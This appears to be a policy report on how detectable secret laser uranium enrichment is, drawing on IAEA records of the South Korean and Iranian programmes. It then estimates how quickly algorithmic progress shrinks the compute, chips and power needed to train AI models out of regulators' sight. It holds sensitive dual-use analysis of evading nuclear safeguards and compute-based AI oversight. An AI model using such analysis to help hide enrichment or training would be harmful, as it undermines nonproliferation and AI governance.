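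Lasers might not help a secret programme avoid leaving traces of uranium. In 2005, four IAEA staff members expected laser enrichment to be "messy" and to leave abundant traces of the feed, product and tails (Whichello, Chitumbo and colleagues, *The Emerging Safeguards Challenge of Laser Isotope Separation Technologies*). Their judgement is more credible because they otherwise stressed how hard a laser plant would be to find. But they were writing about laser enrichment in general, and a plant using condensation repression may be less messy because the uranium stays as hexafluoride, as it does in centrifuges.

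The mix of minor isotopes in the particles might also show inspectors that someone had used a laser, if lasers enrich uranium-235 but do little to enrich the other light isotopes, as theory suggests. *Forensic Signatures from Laser Isotope Separation* (Burns, 2022), a master's thesis at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is among the early studies of such evidence.

Traces are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one, because inspectors usually have to get close to a site to collect them. The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA take samples at suspected undeclared sites, but other evidence normally has to draw its attention to a site first. If a laser plant gave weaker early clues, inspectors might never take the samples that would expose it.

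### Purchases and people

Purchases are one of those early clues, and probably the signature that laser enrichment weakens most. Whichello and colleagues, at the agency that would have to find the plant, wrote that the laser and vacuum systems for enrichment would be "virtually indistinguishable" from those that companies buy or build for common industrial uses. They also thought that advances in solid-state lasers over the previous decade had made suitable systems widely available. Their assessment agrees with the critics' argument about ordinary equipment.

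Export officials can also watch for purchases of lasers. Laser Focus World reports that Snyder considered acquiring the main laser systems the biggest technological hurdle for a state, and wanted governments to focus on regulating lasers capable of enriching uranium to weapon grade. A centrifuge programme doesn't need such lasers, so an order for them could point to a kind of enrichment that officials would otherwise overlook. But lasers also have many legitimate buyers in medicine, telecommunications and defence, and controls strict enough to reveal much would burden many of these buyers.

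The more specialised the equipment has to be, the less the signature weakens. Orders for the custom-made parts that Robert Shaw described to The National Interest would be most revealing if a country tried to copy SILEX closely and needed outside suppliers. They would be less revealing if the country adapted commercial lasers or built its own. Laser plants that use uranium hexafluoride, like centrifuge plants, also need equipment that can handle this corrosive gas. That equipment probably has far fewer uses outside the nuclear industry than lasers do.

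Specialists' recruitment, training, travel and publications can reveal a programme. Centrifuge specialists are fairly rare and most have worked in nuclear programmes, so an unusual group of them would attract attention. Laser specialists, by contrast, work in many universities and companies. Snyder describes laser expertise as more widely available worldwide and cites published research on condensation repression with substitutes for uranium. Such publications can help analysts see which countries have relevant skills, but most of the people writing them have peaceful aims.

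This signature does not disappear, because a laser plant needs more than laser specialists. Snyder thinks that if any part of the process is difficult, it is probably recovering the enriched gas and handling it between stages. That work requires people who understand uranium processing, as a centrifuge plant does. Laser researchers and uranium chemists working together would therefore be a better clue for an analyst than either group alone.

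How much these signatures matter also depends on who is looking for the plant. An intelligence agency that recruits an insider may not need to notice the building or its power supply. An inspector with only satellite images and trade records would find a laser plant harder to identify.

### Why uranium supply remains a control

Enrichment separates U-235 from U-238 but does not create U-235. A better process can use less electricity, fewer stages and less floor space, but it cannot extract 25 kg of U-235 from uranium that contains only 20 kg.

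Natural uranium contains about 7.1 kg of U-235 per tonne. Even a perfect process that left no U-235 in the tails would therefore need at least

25 / 7.1 ≈ 3.5 tonnes

of natural uranium for one significant quantity. A plant that made 90% enriched uranium and left 0.25% U-235 in its tails would need about 5.4 tonnes. Going from that ordinary plant to a perfect one saves about a third of the uranium, and no further improvement can save more. By contrast, the change from diffusion to modern centrifuges reduced electricity use by 98%.

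A plant could also start with other materials, though the tonnage would differ. A tonne of reactor fuel at 5% contains about 50 kg of U-235, so a country could in theory start with half a tonne. In most countries without nuclear weapons, that fuel is under safeguards, so the country would have to divert it. Old tails contain less U-235, so a plant would need at least 10 tonnes of them at 0.25%. If lasers make tails useful as feed, inspectors have more reason to account for them carefully.

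This control has to cover more than uranium hexafluoride, because AVLIS uses uranium metal. CSIS mistakenly treats hexafluoride as essential to all enrichment. The IAEA's 2019 guide, *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, allows for feed in "various chemical forms". Inspectors who watched only hexafluoride production could miss a plant that used metal.

Both forms still require mined uranium to be chemically converted. Whichello and colleagues suggest that the conversion plants might give signs of secret laser enrichment. Even with better lasers, a country that hid its enrichment hall could still have to explain missing uranium or an unexpected conversion plant.

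Tracking uranium has limits, because the quantities are small by the nuclear industry's standards. The World Nuclear University's example reactor uses fuel made from 140 tonnes of natural uranium a year, and 5.4 tonnes is less than 4% of that. A country with its own mines might also have uranium that never crosses a border. Tracking therefore works best where a country imports its uranium or has already placed it under safeguards.

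### How the IAEA has prepared

At a declared laser plant, IAEA inspectors could use many of their existing methods, which include checking a plant's design, measuring the uranium entering and leaving, taking samples, and using cameras and seals. To find a secret plant, they have to recognise clues before they know where to look.

*Nuclear Proliferation Using Laser Isotope Separation*, a 2001 paper from the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore for an IAEA symposium, proposed a systematic way to recognise signs of secret nuclear work, using AVLIS as its example. It said that the existing list of clues might need to expand to cover new technologies. It also warned that the IAEA had limited resources for inspections, and that most suspicions would probably concern established methods.

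Four years later, Whichello and colleagues examined how well the IAEA's tools would detect laser enrichment. These tools included the Additional Protocol, environmental samples, satellite images and the agency's overall evaluation of each country. They identified areas where the tools were inadequate, in the hope of encouraging better ones. In 2010 the agency ran an exercise at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, where inspectors practiced taking environmental samples at a mock laser enrichment site.

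These efforts did not produce much expertise. The IAEA called its experience with lasers very limited and, in the same report, complained of a general lack of staff expertise, according to The National Interest in 2013.

The IAEA's 2019 guide still takes a centrifuge plant as its base case and says its information can apply "in general" to other methods, including lasers. That is reasonable for accounting, because inspectors can weigh uranium the same way however it was enriched. It is less helpful for checking the equipment, because an inspector has to know what a laser unit can do to judge whether an operator could change it to make weapon-grade material.

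Laser enrichment also seems to be a low priority for the IAEA at present. The agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists better safeguards for enrichment plants among the 17 capabilities that most need outside support. In it, the agency asks for training on gas centrifuge plants and names small reactors, floating reactors and fusion, but does not name laser enrichment. Some of the general improvements the agency seeks would still help with laser enrichment, such as better analysis of nuclear trade, more laboratory capacity for environmental samples and new kinds of satellite data. Much of this work depends on voluntary contributions from governments, beyond the agency's regular budget.

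Focusing on centrifuges first is defensible while they do almost all the world's enrichment. It becomes harder to defend as GLE approaches commercial production, because training inspectors and developing inspection methods take years. The secrecy around SILEX complicates inspections but need not prevent them, because the IAEA already works under agreements that protect sensitive technology.

Paducah could give inspectors the experience they lack, if the United States offered the plant for inspection and the IAEA selected it. Inspectors could then learn how much power the equipment actually uses, what particles it leaves and which parts are distinctive. Because Paducah is licensed for more than 600 times the output of Snyder's model, its size and layout would reveal little about a secret plant, but its particles and equipment would be much more useful.

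## What past laser enrichment programmes show

No commercial laser enrichment plant is running yet, so past programmes are the best practical evidence of how hard laser enrichment is and whether outsiders detect secret work. The United States and a few other countries worked openly and on a large scale, so their results mainly show how hard it is. South Korea, Iran and Iraq worked in secret, and IAEA reports describe in some detail how inspectors learned of the work in South Korea and Iran.

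### The American programme

Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory were the first to report enriching uranium with lasers, at a conference in June 1974, according to the optics society Optica. Their work grew into the American AVLIS programme. The laboratory says about $2 billion was invested there. It also says a full-scale pilot plant demonstrated the process for "special nuclear materials" (a legal category that includes plutonium and highly enriched uranium) in the early 1990s and for commercial uranium in the late 1990s.

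For a long time, nobody knew what a commercial plant would cost. In August 1991 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Uranium Enrichment* that independent experts expected the demonstration to succeed. But it found that by the end of 1992 the demonstration would not have produced the cost figures needed for a full evaluation, and the Energy Department would not have shown how to fit AVLIS into the existing fuel supply. According to the National Academies' *Findings and Recommendations*, the programme had begun before the country fully appreciated how much foreign competition its industry would face in the 1990s.

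USEC took over AVLIS in 1995 and expected to operate it commercially in 2004, according to GlobalSecurity.org's *Laser Isotope Separation Uranium Enrichment*. It stopped work on AVLIS on 9 June 1999, less than a year after it became a private company. USEC (1999) said it had spent about $100 million on AVLIS since becoming private. Recent test runs had revealed problems that would take at least another year to solve and would raise the cost of a plant above the earlier estimate of $2.5 billion. Even if those problems were solved, the company expected the return to be too low for the risk, given the trend in enrichment prices.

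Nuclear Engineering International published a more favourable account, in which the decision was "no reflection" on the technology. It attributed the decision to falling enrichment prices, the rising cost of running the old diffusion plants and the need to keep paying dividends. The pilot plant had reached 80% of its target efficiency in several tests, and engineers had upgrades ready to make up about half the shortfall.

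These accounts are broadly consistent, because in both the plant enriched uranium but had not yet performed well enough, and USEC was unwilling to pay to finish the work. The company kept its AVLIS patents and turned to SILEX, which people at the time thought would be simpler and cheaper, according to Laser Focus World's *US Enrichment Corp. shuts down AVLIS* (1999). The decision is therefore evidence against AVLIS as an investment, but much weaker evidence against laser enrichment in general.

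### Other open programmes and the doubts about SILEX

France abandoned its AVLIS programme, SILVA. Japan also had a major AVLIS programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany all ended their work on MLIS, the method that breaks molecules. South Africa once announced that its version of MLIS was ready to make reactor fuel. None of these programmes produced a commercial plant.

Several countries have enriched uranium with AVLIS, according to GlobalSecurity.org. The principle is simple, but production requires equipment that works reliably for long periods in harsh conditions, and no country achieved that with AVLIS. The same page concludes that laser enrichment "may be beyond the reach of even technically advanced states", which is a fair description of production but too strong for enrichment as such.

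John Lyman, then at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited Silex Systems with three IAEA representatives in February 2005. He concluded that the SILEX process was "not currently capable of producing significant amounts" of highly enriched uranium, according to Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation* (2007). The equipment could treat only a small share of the uranium passing through it.

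Lyman's finding is 21 years old, and GLE has since run a much larger prototype. He was also describing immature engineering, not a physical limit, and he expected a mature plant to do far better. But the finding qualifies Clements's point that Silex Systems developed the process with only about 40 employees. After 13 years of work on uranium, that small team's equipment was apparently still far short of what production would need.

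### Does failing on cost matter to a weapons programme?

USEC needed AVLIS to earn a profit in a market where competitors already had centrifuges. A government that wants a bomb doesn't need a profit, and it needs far less separative work than a commercial supplier does. USEC's rate of return is therefore little guide to whether laser enrichment would suit such a government. Livermore's demonstration with special nuclear materials came years before the one with commercial uranium, which illustrates that a process can be useful to a government before it is commercially viable.

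However, some of the cost of AVLIS came from unsolved engineering problems, so AVLIS is a poor match for Ford's example of South Africa, whose process merely wasted electricity. A determined government can get more electricity more easily than it can get reliable lasers or people who can fix them. One of the world's best laser laboratories still had a performance gap after 25 years and about $2 billion, so a country with fewer specialists would probably struggle too, even if it ignored the cost.

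Copying a finished design would be easier than Livermore's work on AVLIS. AVLIS's history can't show how much easier, because it never became a finished design. Iran is the closest test case, since it received foreign laser equipment and training.

### South Korea's experiments

South Korean scientists enriched uranium with AVLIS at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in early 2000. The government disclosed this work to the IAEA on 23 August 2004. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the scientists used 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal in three experiments and produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. It averaged 10.2% U-235, and some of it reached 77%.

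The 77% figure attracted attention because it is not far below weapon-grade, but the quantity is at least as informative. At the average enrichment level, 200 milligrams contains about 20 milligrams of U-235. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg, about 1.2 million times as much. The scientists also recovered less than a thousandth of the U-235 in their starting metal. Their result is good evidence that a capable laboratory can reach high enrichment with lasers, but almost no evidence that it can make a useful amount.

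The institute began basic laser research in the mid-1960s and later moved on to MLIS and then AVLIS, with some foreign assistance. The IAEA counted at least ten AVLIS-related experiments with uranium between 1993 and 2000. The wider programme went undeclared for about 11 years, and the enrichment itself for more than four. The government said that about 14 scientists took part and that only the institute's president had authorised the experiments. The uranium metal came from a stock of about 154 kg that South Korea had made in the 1980s and also not declared.

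*The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, cites a 2001 Livermore article which recalled that people had regarded AVLIS as "too difficult" for a typical country of middling wealth that wanted nuclear weapons. South Korea's experience doesn't refute that view, because the country was technically advanced and had done three decades of laser research.

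South Korea disclosed the experiments itself, but inspectors were already asking questions. The IAEA asked to visit the institute's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. Its Additional Protocol came into force in February 2004. Inspectors visited in March but could not take environmental samples, and South Korean officials still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material. Five months later, South Korea reported the experiments in the first declaration the protocol required.

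South Korea's government said it had learned of the laser enrichment experiments only in June 2004. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* supports this, reporting that the research institute did not inform its ministry until then. The research institute seems to have thought it could conceal such a small amount of uranium. If so, the new legal duty to report probably did more to reveal the experiments than anything inspectors saw at the laser centre.

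Sampling had worked better elsewhere in the country. In 1997 the IAEA found two particles containing plutonium at a research reactor in Seoul, left over from an undeclared experiment 15 years earlier. South Korea did not admit to the experiment until March 2004. Old traces can expose a very small operation, but only if inspectors can get into the room where it took place. Even then, a government can delay explaining them for years.

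### Iran's programme before 2003

Iran's laser programme was larger and relied much more on foreign help. According to the IAEA (2004), Iran signed contracts with four foreign suppliers between 1975 and 1998. The early equipment either never worked properly or never fully arrived. A laboratory in Tehran supplied under a 1991 contract did enrich uranium. The contract required only a milligram of uranium enriched to 3% U-235 within eight hours. The laboratory's best average enrichment was 8%, with a peak of 13%.

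That laboratory worked fairly well until 1994, when the foreign scientists finished their part. Afterwards the Iranian team had constant technical problems and was unable to separate isotopes there again. Iran said it had vaporised 500 grams of the 8 kg of uranium metal assigned to the experiments and collected only milligrams of enriched uranium.

In 2002 Iran set up a pilot plant at Lashkar Ab'ad, west of Tehran, and ran experiments there for a few months, until January 2003. It declared an enrichment level of 0.8%, barely above natural uranium. *Focusing on Iran's Laser Enrichment Program* (Ferguson and Boureston, 2004) reports that IAEA experts estimated the plant could process about a gram of uranium an hour but could not run continuously. At that rate, even if it had run continuously and all its output had been weapon-grade, the plant would have needed about three years to make one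 significant quantity.

Iran's contract called for a system that could enrich uranium to between 3.5% and 7%, but IAEA experts believed that the complete system, as designed, could have made highly enriched uranium. The supplier could not get export licences for all the equipment, and Iran had limited success buying the missing parts elsewhere. Iran argued that the equipment it did receive could have made highly enriched uranium only in gram quantities.

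Iran's record is fairly strong evidence that laser enrichment was hard even for a government not seeking a profit. Iran had money, imported equipment and foreign training, and it still made only milligrams with lasers. It did far better with centrifuges. Between February 2007 and February 2011 its main centrifuge plant produced about 3.6 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2011).

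The comparison is not entirely fair, because A. Q. Khan's network gave Iran designs for a centrifuge that already worked, while nobody was selling a proven laser plant. Ferguson and Boureston suggest that Iran chose centrifuges for this reason and may have kept lasers as a backup. Export controls were also useful in this case, because Iran, unlike the builders of Kemp's basic centrifuges, could not finish its laser plant without export-controlled goods.

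### How Iran's laser work came to light

Western governments had suspected for years that Iran was working on laser enrichment, and Ferguson and Boureston cite American and German intelligence reports of this work. In September 2000, US pressure stopped a Russian institute from selling Iran a laser, although it was not powerful enough to fall under export controls. So Iran's purchases attracted attention even though lasers have many ordinary uses, but suspicion did not give inspectors access.

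The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, disclosed the location of the laser site, Lashkar Ab'ad. It held press conferences in August 2002 and February 2003, and its information also covered the centrifuge site at Natanz. In May 2003 the IAEA asked Iran about the laser site. Iran dismantled the pilot plant that month, refused a visit in July and let inspectors in on 12 August. The table lists Iran's explanations as the IAEA recorded them.

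| Date in 2003 | Iran's account of its laser work |
|---|---|
| May | It had a substantial laser programme but had done nothing related to enrichment. |
| August | The Lashkar Ab'ad laboratory had worked on fusion and on the study of light absorption, without nuclear material. |
| Early October | It had imported laser-related equipment in 1992 and 2000, but not for enrichment. |
| 21 October | It had enriched uranium with lasers in Tehran and had built a pilot plant at Lashkar Ab'ad. |

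The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), issued two weeks after the August visit, reports that inspectors saw staff making and testing lasers but no activity directly related to enrichment. A tip had correctly named the building, but the inspectors could not establish what Iran had done there. Ferguson and Boureston date the confirmation of the programme to this visit, which the IAEA's account does not support.

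Iran admitted to the laser programme in October, after the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a resolution giving it until the end of the month to make a full disclosure. By then inspectors had also found particles of highly enriched uranium at Iran's centrifuge sites that did not match anything it had declared. Iran may have admitted to the laser work mainly because its whole account was losing credibility. In its November 2003 report under the same title, the IAEA recorded that Iran had acknowledged 12 years of laser enrichment work.

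Iran then presented the dismantled equipment for inspection. In December 2003 inspectors took environmental samples from two instruments used to measure enriched uranium for the laser programme, and the samples contained no uranium particles. This is weak evidence against relying on the "messy" traces that IAEA staff later expected from laser enrichment, since such instruments would have handled very little uranium. The IAEA finished its review in November 2004 and found Iran's description consistent with the evidence. It could not account for all the uranium, because Iran said it had discarded much of the vaporised metal as waste.

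### Iraq, and later claims about Iran

Much less detail is available on Iraq. The National Interest reports that, according to the IAEA, Iraq also once had a secret laser enrichment programme, but it gives no dates, quantities or account of how inspectors found out. Inspectors may have discovered the laser work after the 1991 Gulf War, as they did Iraq's electromagnetic separation. If so, the case is weak evidence of what normal inspections can detect, because defeat forced Iraq to open its laboratories, which few governments have to do.

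In February 2010, Iran's government announced that it possessed laser enrichment technology. It said it would not use the technology, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's laser technology stirs nuclear fears*. The IAEA asked for details, but a year later Iran had not provided any. In 2013 the Institute for Science and International Security used satellite images and public information to argue that the programme might still be active.

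In February 2014 Iran agreed to provide information about the Lashkar Ab'ad laser centre, which inspectors had seen before, and to arrange a technical visit by 15 May (IAEA, 2014). In May 2014 the IAEA reported to its Board that Iran had carried out all seven agreed measures, including the visit, and that the agency was still analysing the information.

None of this confirmed that Iran had resumed enriching uranium with lasers. The 2010 announcement is weak evidence because Iran had a political interest in sounding advanced, and "possessing the technology" could refer only to the laser enrichment it had done years before. The 2013 claim rested on signs of activity at a laser centre, but the August 2003 visit had shown that it is hard to tell what a working laser laboratory is for.

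Outsiders can check even less now. Early in 2026 the IAEA reported that Iran had not allowed inspections at any of its four declared enrichment sites since the strikes of June 2025, according to Scientific American. In September the agency still could not determine the status of the fourth site (Iran International, *IAEA says status of Iran's fourth enrichment site remains unknown*, 2026). Without access even to declared sites, inspectors are poorly placed to rule out a small undeclared laser laboratory.

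### How far the detection record goes

In the South Korean and Iranian cases, the useful leads to laser enrichment came from purchases, an opposition group and a new duty to make declarations. Nobody found it by noticing an unusual building, a heavy electricity supply or waste heat. This fits the estimate that a small laser plant would have weak physical signatures, but the cases also show that such a programme can be discovered in other ways.

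Both programmes became known before either country had made a militarily useful amount of laser-enriched uranium. Governments therefore had time to act, which is what matters for detectability, but mainly because the laser work went badly or stayed small. Iran's programme lasted 12 years by the IAEA's count, long enough that a process that worked well could have produced a great deal of material.

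A weapon-sized plant would be harder to keep hidden for as long as these experiments were. South Korea needed 14 scientists and 3.5 kg of uranium. A plant making one significant quantity would need at least 3.5 tonnes of uranium, a thousand times as much, along with equipment that ran for months and people to maintain it. These would create more opportunities for a leak, a suspicious order or a discrepancy in the uranium accounts.

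The cases also involve older methods, mostly AVLIS, which uses uranium metal. Inspectors had grounds to question Iran's interest in the metal because its planned reactors had no obvious need for it. A copy of SILEX would instead use uranium hexafluoride, which a country with a declared centrifuge programme already has a reason to make.

No country is known to have built a weapon with laser-enriched uranium. Several governments had decades to try, so this is some evidence that the method is difficult. It is weaker evidence that secret attempts get caught, because analysts can count only the programmes that someone exposed or admitted to. They would miss a laboratory that made a few milligrams and dismantled its equipment, if no informant or new declaration revealed it.

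## How fast algorithms reduce the computing power AI training needs

Enriching a given amount of uranium to a given level takes the same number of SWU whichever machine does the work. Developers measure the work of training an artificial intelligence (AI) model in arithmetic operations, but better methods let them reach the same result with fewer operations. If only a huge data centre can train a model today, a much smaller one may be able to do so in a few years, but estimates of how many years vary widely.

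### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A language model learns by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, its parameters, while it processes text in short pieces called tokens. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, the compute is roughly

C ≈ 6ND.

By this formula, training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text would take about 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed that level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

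Regulators use training compute because large runs are conspicuous and depend on few suppliers. A large run needs thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and the chips can draw as much power as a town. Only a handful of companies design the chips, manufacture them or build the machines used to make them. Regulators can also estimate a run's compute before it starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it has been trained.

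### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Researchers usually track it by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. If an old method needs C operations to reach some score and a new method needs C/f, the efficiency gain is f. Better training data usually counts toward this gain, even though data isn't an algorithm.

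In an early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained later models and counted the operations each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image-recognition model of 2012. By 2019 the best model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

That method is direct, but the result depends on details such as how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy about two-thirds of the way through training. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also found faster progress in translation and in the games Go and Dota, but were unsure how far any of these trends would apply to other tasks.

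For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead of retraining. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a known formula for a model's error in predicting text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year's better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D, and they estimated the size of that effect from their data. Because compute is proportional to N times D, savings in the two multiply. For example, if better methods halved the parameters needed every 24 months and the data needed every 12 months, they would halve the compute needed every 8 months.

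Their central estimate was that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance fell 2.7-fold each year. That means it halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. This estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

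The uncertainty is larger than that interval suggests. The method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the lead author, called this assumption "clearly false" and wrote that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

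### Newer and faster estimates

In the same article Ho gave a new best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this one includes post-training. It is a rough estimate, based on Ho's judgement after comparing several studies.

Some of those studies use a simpler method. The analyst picks a capability level, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draws a line through them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combined such lines, giving different weights to different capability levels, and estimated that the compute needed falls sixtyfold each year, or by half every two months. The median line gave only a 16-fold yearly fall, and the author, Aaron Scher, had an overall guess of 20-fold, according to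 Epoch AI.

A few models can distort these trend lines. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that treating that gap as a month of progress would make compute needs appear to fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year. Developers can also train models to do well on particular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is on real work.

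The fast estimates are still relevant to how soon others could catch up with a known model, because a follower can use every available shortcut, including post-training. They are poor evidence for an exact rate. There is stronger support for the claim that compute needs fall severalfold a year, since several different methods point to it, though Ho himself calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

### Gains that appear only at large scale

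All these estimates assume that efficiency improves by the same factor for every developer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by comparing the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. They also varied the transformer's newer features one at a time and measured the effect on compute.

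At small scale, the tested improvements together cut training compute by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for other improvements still left the total below 100. Ho and colleagues' method implies a factor of about 22,000 over the same period.

The gap narrowed when they looked at larger runs. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended that trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and estimated that the move to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and the other improvements a factor of 2.6. Together, these multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For runs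 of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would give in a decade.

The experiments support the finding that gains depend on scale more strongly than they support the exact totals. The LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends the trend about 100,000-fold. That estimate has also changed substantially between versions of the paper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes an earlier total of 6,930, about twice the current one. The study stops at 2023 and includes neither experiments with better data nor post-training.

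Patel and Han tested the effect of better data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). They trained small models with public methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and evaluated them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods alone reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold per year. As in Gundlach's experiments, multiplying the separate gains would have overstated the total.

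This is some of the most direct evidence about small runs, and it suggests that the compute they need halves about every 18 months. But Patel and Han used only public methods and data, and only one set of tests. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because a large model can train on poor text without much harm. If so, small developers benefit relatively more from better data, while large developers benefit relatively more from better designs.

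### Why scale matters for a small, hidden run

Some algorithmic innovations may save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of an innovation that cuts compute fourfold in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP. If innovations work this way, then as the run needed to match today's largest models shrinks, each new innovation saves less and each further halving takes longer. A trend measured on the largest models would then overstate how fast that run could become small enough to hide.

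Past progress may also be a poor guide because a developer can switch from LSTMs to transformers only once. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture-of-experts model, a transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. As training runs grow, its measured advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. But its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold, so a developer who already uses a modern transformer gets none of that apparent yearly growth.

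But the small runs in these experiments are far smaller than any that would worry a regulator. A single modern chip could complete a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP in under a minute. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is 100 million times larger, and well above the level at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated gains in the thousands. Their finding is weak evidence that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would miss most of the benefit of new methods, but a better reason to doubt that the compute needed could keep shrinking at the same rate for many years.

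Small-scale progress may also have been slow because few people were looking for it. Past progress favoured large runs, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests this may be because developers were increasing their compute. A government forced to work with few chips would look for methods that suit small runs. There is a little evidence that such methods exist. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports that in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, nearly all the time saved between 2024 and 2026 came from reducing the number of operations.

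A hidden developer might not know the best methods either. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability, while improvements shared across the industry account for only a 7.5-fold gain. If the compute needed halves every 8 months, a 61-fold gap equals almost four years of progress. Leaks, published research and hiring could narrow the gap.

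### A worked example

If the computing power needed to train a model halves every 8 months, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ FLOP after about 27 months and 10²⁴ after about 53, because each tenfold fall takes log₂10, or about 3.3, halvings.

To convert this into chips, assume a 90-day run in which each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is roughly 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so each chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the first run needs

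10²⁶ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips.

The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers, networking and cooling.

| Training compute | Time from now | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 27 months | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 53 months | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

The last run would fit in a modest computer room, but it would still draw about nine times as much power as an efficient centrifuge plant making one weapon's worth of uranium a year. Stretching the run to 180 days would reduce the number of chips needed to 160. The calculation covers only the final run, not the experiments, failed attempts and data preparation that also take compute.

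The halving time matters more than these engineering assumptions. The next table repeats the calculation with the main halving-time estimates for language models, assuming each rate is the same at every scale.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.57-fold | 61 months | 123 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 scale | 2.1-fold | 37 months | 74 months |
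| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 28 months | 56 months |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
| MIRI, highest estimate | 60-fold | 7 months | 14 months |

Depending on the estimate, a regulator could have about one year or about ten before 320 chips are enough. Averaging the rows would be a mistake because they cover different things. The slowest estimate comes from runs much too small to produce a dangerous model, and the fastest is for catching up on benchmarks.

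The calculation also holds the capability fixed while the leading models keep improving. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would use more than a thousand times as much compute after 53 months. The small developer would then have matched a model about four and a half years old, which may or may not still be dangerous.

### Better chips

Better chips reduce the hardware, money and electricity a run takes, but not the number of operations it needs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the chips for the run in the example would cost about 24 times less after 27 months, because better algorithms would cut the cost by a factor of ten and better hardware would cut it by a further factor of 2.4.

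The power needed for a given amount of computing is falling too. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI says the largest centres now draw nearly a gigawatt. That is about 0.65 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, roughly half the figure in the worked example. On such hardware, the run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 2 megawatts.

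### Distillation

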